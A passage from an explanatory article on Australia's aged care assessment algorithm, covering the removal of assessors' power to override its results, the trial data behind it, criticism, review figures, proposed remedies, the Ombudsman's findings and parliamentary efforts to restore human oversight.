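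The same rules do give officials a choice about extra respite care. Older people can spend up to 63 days a year in residential respite care, which gives their carers a break. The head of the department may extend this, more than once, by up to 21 days at a time because of carer stress, the severity of the person's condition, the carer's absence or "any other relevant matter". An official can therefore consider the exhaustion of Joan's daughter when deciding on extra respite days, but not when deciding the level of help at home.

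### How the override disappeared

*Dot points on override* (2026), a set of Department of Health, Disability and Ageing emails and papers released under freedom of information, shows that the department planned to tell assessors about the change in a new edition of the assessment manual, to be sent out on 31 October 2025, the day before the scheme started. The new edition allowed assessors to override the result only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They were not to use the override to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4.

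The department described this as a clarification, but wrote in its talking points for calls to assessment organisations that overrides were "now limited" to these cases. A prepared list of questions and answers included "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, writes that assessors had been told they could use their judgement on the algorithm's results.

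Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, more than a year before the new manual. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, cites released emails in which the department told the minister, Sam Rae, about the ban on overrides three days before the scheme began.

According to the list of questions and answers, assessors could not override the result even for First Nations people, but were to consider using tests designed for them. If staff were asked whether the calculation would take hardship or other extenuating circumstances into account, they were to describe the algorithm's three stages, none of which mentions hardship.

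The override function stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for the permitted cases. It prompted them for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the organisations as part of managing their contracts.

The department said the change was based on "clear legal guidance", and the Ombudsman also found that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the result. The main dispute is therefore about what the law should allow.

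### What the trials tested

Development of the tool began in 2020. In a small trial in 2022, overseen by Flinders University, assessors used it to assess actors who played older people. A three-month national trial began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The department often cites these assessments as the basis of the algorithm.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed whether data from the national trial were good enough to build a classification system that would at first run alongside human funding assessments. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding. The review expressly excluded the question of whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry understood that the department would do substantial testing first, and that the results would help determine how much responsibility a person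 would keep.

The review also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the detailed scales for incontinence or the scale for depression in older people, at most about 660 people for each. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for these tests. Even so, an algorithm built on 22,002 assessments may draw on only a few hundred for some of the people with the most complicated needs. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

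Aged Care Guide, an information service for older people and their families, reports evidence from a Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout. This doesn't necessarily contradict the department, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and gathered data for the algorithm rather than testing whether the finished algorithm gives people the right level. The department also told the Ombudsman that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

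If the department kept both the algorithm's result and the assessor's recommendation for each of those 200,000 assessments, it could count how often the two differed and in which direction, then ask independent clinicians to review a sample of the disagreements.

### The government's case for a fixed result

Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible for home support, told the inquiry that "the old system wasn't working". Assessors had so much discretion that people with similar needs could get very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at the highest of the four old levels, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. Clients had accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh saw as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

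These are good reasons to worry about the old system. A difference as large as 25% against 60% is hard to explain by health alone, though some places have older or sicker populations. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may also have been saving for an emergency or unable to find a care worker.

The 2022 trial with actors was well suited to measuring inconsistency between assessors. If ten assessors had each interviewed the same actor and recommended a level, any differences would have come from the assessors. The department could then have repeated this with the algorithm to see how much of the variation remained.

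Some inconsistency would remain, because assessors can still answer differently about the same person, even though the algorithm treats identical answers identically. A strict assessor and a generous one could put Joan on different sides of the boundary at 25. Pugh told the inquiry that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it".

The department also argues that money for aged care is limited and that standard results share it out fairly. If the total budget doesn't change, a higher level for Joan may mean a longer wait for someone her assessor doesn't see. This is probably the government's best argument against letting assessors decide alone, but it does not rule out a limited power to correct bad results.

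### The objections

Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant, served on the working group that helped design the tool. She told HelloCare that the group had intended to include assessors' notes and adjustments, and called the result a fundamental betrayal of that intention. She now receives home care herself and says her costs have risen while her support has effectively been cut.

Assessors in the trials also told the department that they valued the free-text fields for notes. The department kept the fields, but Atkinson said it was "not practical" to feed them into the algorithm. A delegate can read a page of notes even if the algorithm can't use them. If the assessor writes that Joan left the gas on twice last week, a delegate with the power to override the result could take this into account.

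The person who started the petition has a partner with a brain tumour that affects balance and strength. The partner was at level 3 of 4 under the old system and, after reassessment, at level 3 of 8. The petition says this pays for a fraction of the previous support and that physiotherapy will have to stop. One family's account can't show how common such results are, but it illustrates how much support a person can lose when placed at a low level. When the new scheme began, the department did not reassess people already receiving packages, so a drop like this may appear only years later, when someone's condition has worsened and they ask for more help.

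Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 validated tools has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the assessment tool combines the scores. This is only partly convincing, because random errors in several scores can cancel out and many applicants never complete some of the tests. The steep boundaries are a bigger concern, since one wrong point can shift the result by three levels. The article is more convincing when it says that no studies have examined how accurately integrated assessments predict the services people use and what happens to them.

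The department has suggested that wrong results come from wrong answers. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had "missed the point" by blaming assessors. The fault could lie in either the answers or the algorithm, and the remedies differ. If the assessor entered that Joan can shower alone when she can't, somebody should correct the answer. If all the answers are right and level 4 still leaves her unwashed for most of the week, she needs a different level.

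The objections have spread well beyond the sector. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt, though Robodebt's calculation was itself unlawful.

### Complaints and requests for review

By mid-April 2026, families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints about the tool, and the Ombudsman had begun to investigate (HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026)). Critics, including the motor neurone disease charity MND Australia, objected that the investigation covered the complaints but not the algorithm. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) called for an examination of the system at its core. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination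 Commissioners welcomed the investigation on 22 April and called human oversight, transparency and review essential (Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026)).

An older person who disagrees with a level has 28 days to ask the department to review it. Pugh told the inquiry that the department had registered about 800 requests to review assessment organisations' decisions since November 2025. It had completed 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13%.

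That 13% does not measure how often the algorithm is wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, but many people with bad results never ask. The reviewers presumably have to apply the same rules. They could correct a wrong answer about Joan's shower, but if the answers were right they would have to confirm level 4, however unsuitable it was. Some of the 157 unchanged decisions may therefore have been correct under the rules and still bad for the person.

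### Four ways to correct a result

Since November 2025, the government, the Ombudsman and members of parliament have introduced or proposed several remedies. They differ mainly in whether a person can change only the assessment answers or also the resulting level.

| Remedy | Status in early December 2026 | What a person can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Editing answers after the result | In use since 29 June 2026 | Wrong or missing answers |
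| Escalation of complex cases | The department's preferred alternative to a general override | Results in some complex cases |
| Review for exceptional circumstances | Expected in January 2027 | Results in cases that count as exceptional |
| Substitution by a delegate | Recommended by the Ombudsman | Any result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests |

Post-assessment editing fixes an obvious flaw. Before 29 June, assessors could not change an assessment they had finalised, even if they noticed a mistake. A delegate could ask for a correction only after the decision, within 42 days. Now the delegate can return the assessment to the assessor before deciding, and can then see both the original and the revised result (The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*).

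Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this "a potential workaround that creates extra inefficiencies". Staff may also use it to change the level indirectly. A delegate who thinks Joan should get more than level 4 needs to find only one more point of dependence. If the assessor changes an accurate answer about dressing, Joan will get level 7, but her file will contain a false statement, as files in Colorado did. A more scrupulous assessor would leave a similar applicant at level 4, so the inconsistency the government wanted to remove would return and be harder to see.

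The department could check for this by counting how many people have each independence score. If far more people score 24 than 25, some assessors are probably adjusting answers to get people over the boundary. Comparing the original and revised versions would show whether this happens during editing.

**Escalation** would send a difficult case to someone else. If a small central team handles all such cases, it can treat them more consistently than hundreds of delegates could. But someone has to recognise that Joan's case is complex and take the time to refer it, and Joan may wait longer for help.

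The government has published few details of the planned review for exceptional circumstances, which may turn out to be much the same process. Limiting the review to exceptional cases could be a problem. If the algorithm gives too little weight to wandering at night, for example, thousands of people with dementia might get too low a level, and none of their cases would be exceptional. The review would be best suited to rare combinations of circumstances that the designers did not foresee.

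The providers' association Ageing Australia welcomed the government's announcement that it plans to legislate to allow human intervention in both levels and priorities when the outcome is "clearly incorrect". The law will have to define this phrase. Joan's level 4 follows correctly from her scores, so a cautious official might conclude that nothing can be done. If "incorrect" refers to her care needs, the same official could act. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported on 2 July that a government concession on the tool had failed to calm the anger.

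**Substitution** would let the delegate choose a different level even if every answer is right. It is the only one of the four that would clearly cover Joan's case without requiring it to be complex or exceptional. "Best interests" is the less strict of the two parts of the Ombudsman's test. Clinicians can give evidence on whether a level is clinically inappropriate, but almost any older person would benefit from more help, so "best interests" could justify raising nearly everyone's level unless the law also requires delegates to consider the limited budget.

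Nobody has published figures showing whether delegates with a general override would correct more levels than they would make wrong. The department could start with an existing safeguard, the field that asks for a reason. It could also publish the number of overrides by each organisation and have a second clinician assess a random sample without seeing the first result. An organisation that raised 40% of its clients' levels would then have to explain why.

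Overrides would also help the department find problems in the rules. If 300 delegates each raised a person's level because that person wandered at night, the department would have good evidence that the algorithm should take behaviour into account. Editing the answers to get a higher level would hide that evidence, because the files would show only that these people were less independent.

### The Ombudsman's findings

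The Ombudsman published a report on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change results even when they considered them clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results.

The report also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was to explain automated decisions in plain language, let people seek a review and publish the rules behind the decisions. The other was the proposal for a monitoring body.

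The Ombudsman wrote that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had argued in an internal email that it was not a black box because independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be true. Unlike many learned models, the algorithm consists of score bands and a formula that someone with access can inspect, but outsiders can't check Joan's result without the whole formula.

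The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Its findings therefore give more support for granting delegates the power to correct results than for claiming that most results are wrong. The department only noted the recommendation on substitution and pointed to its narrower escalation process.

### Parliament and the independent review

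*Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), published by the health technology site Yesil Science, reports that in a November interim report a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors can override the algorithm, and found that flawed scoring severely delays care and raises costs. If people end up in hospital because they lack help at home, low levels of home care may save less money than the government expects. To confirm this, researchers would have to compare hospital admissions among people with similar needs but different levels, such as those with independence scores of 24 and 25.

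Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, has introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors change the result when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong, and would require decision letters to explain how the tool was used. The Ombudsman would instead give the power to change results to delegates. The assessor has talked to Joan, but a delegate who sees many files is better placed to notice that one assessor always asks for more. A sensible compromise would be for the assessor to propose a different level and the delegate to approve it.

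The petition says that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities. It expects to publish the report and present it to parliament in the first half of 2027, after the exceptional-circumstances route is due to open. The reviewers could have two experienced clinicians separately assess a few hundred applicants and each recommend a level without seeing the algorithm's result. If the clinicians disagreed with each other as often as with the algorithm, that would support the government's view that individual judgement is too inconsistent. If they mostly agreed with each other and often thought the algorithm's level was too low, there would be a much stronger case for letting delegates change it.
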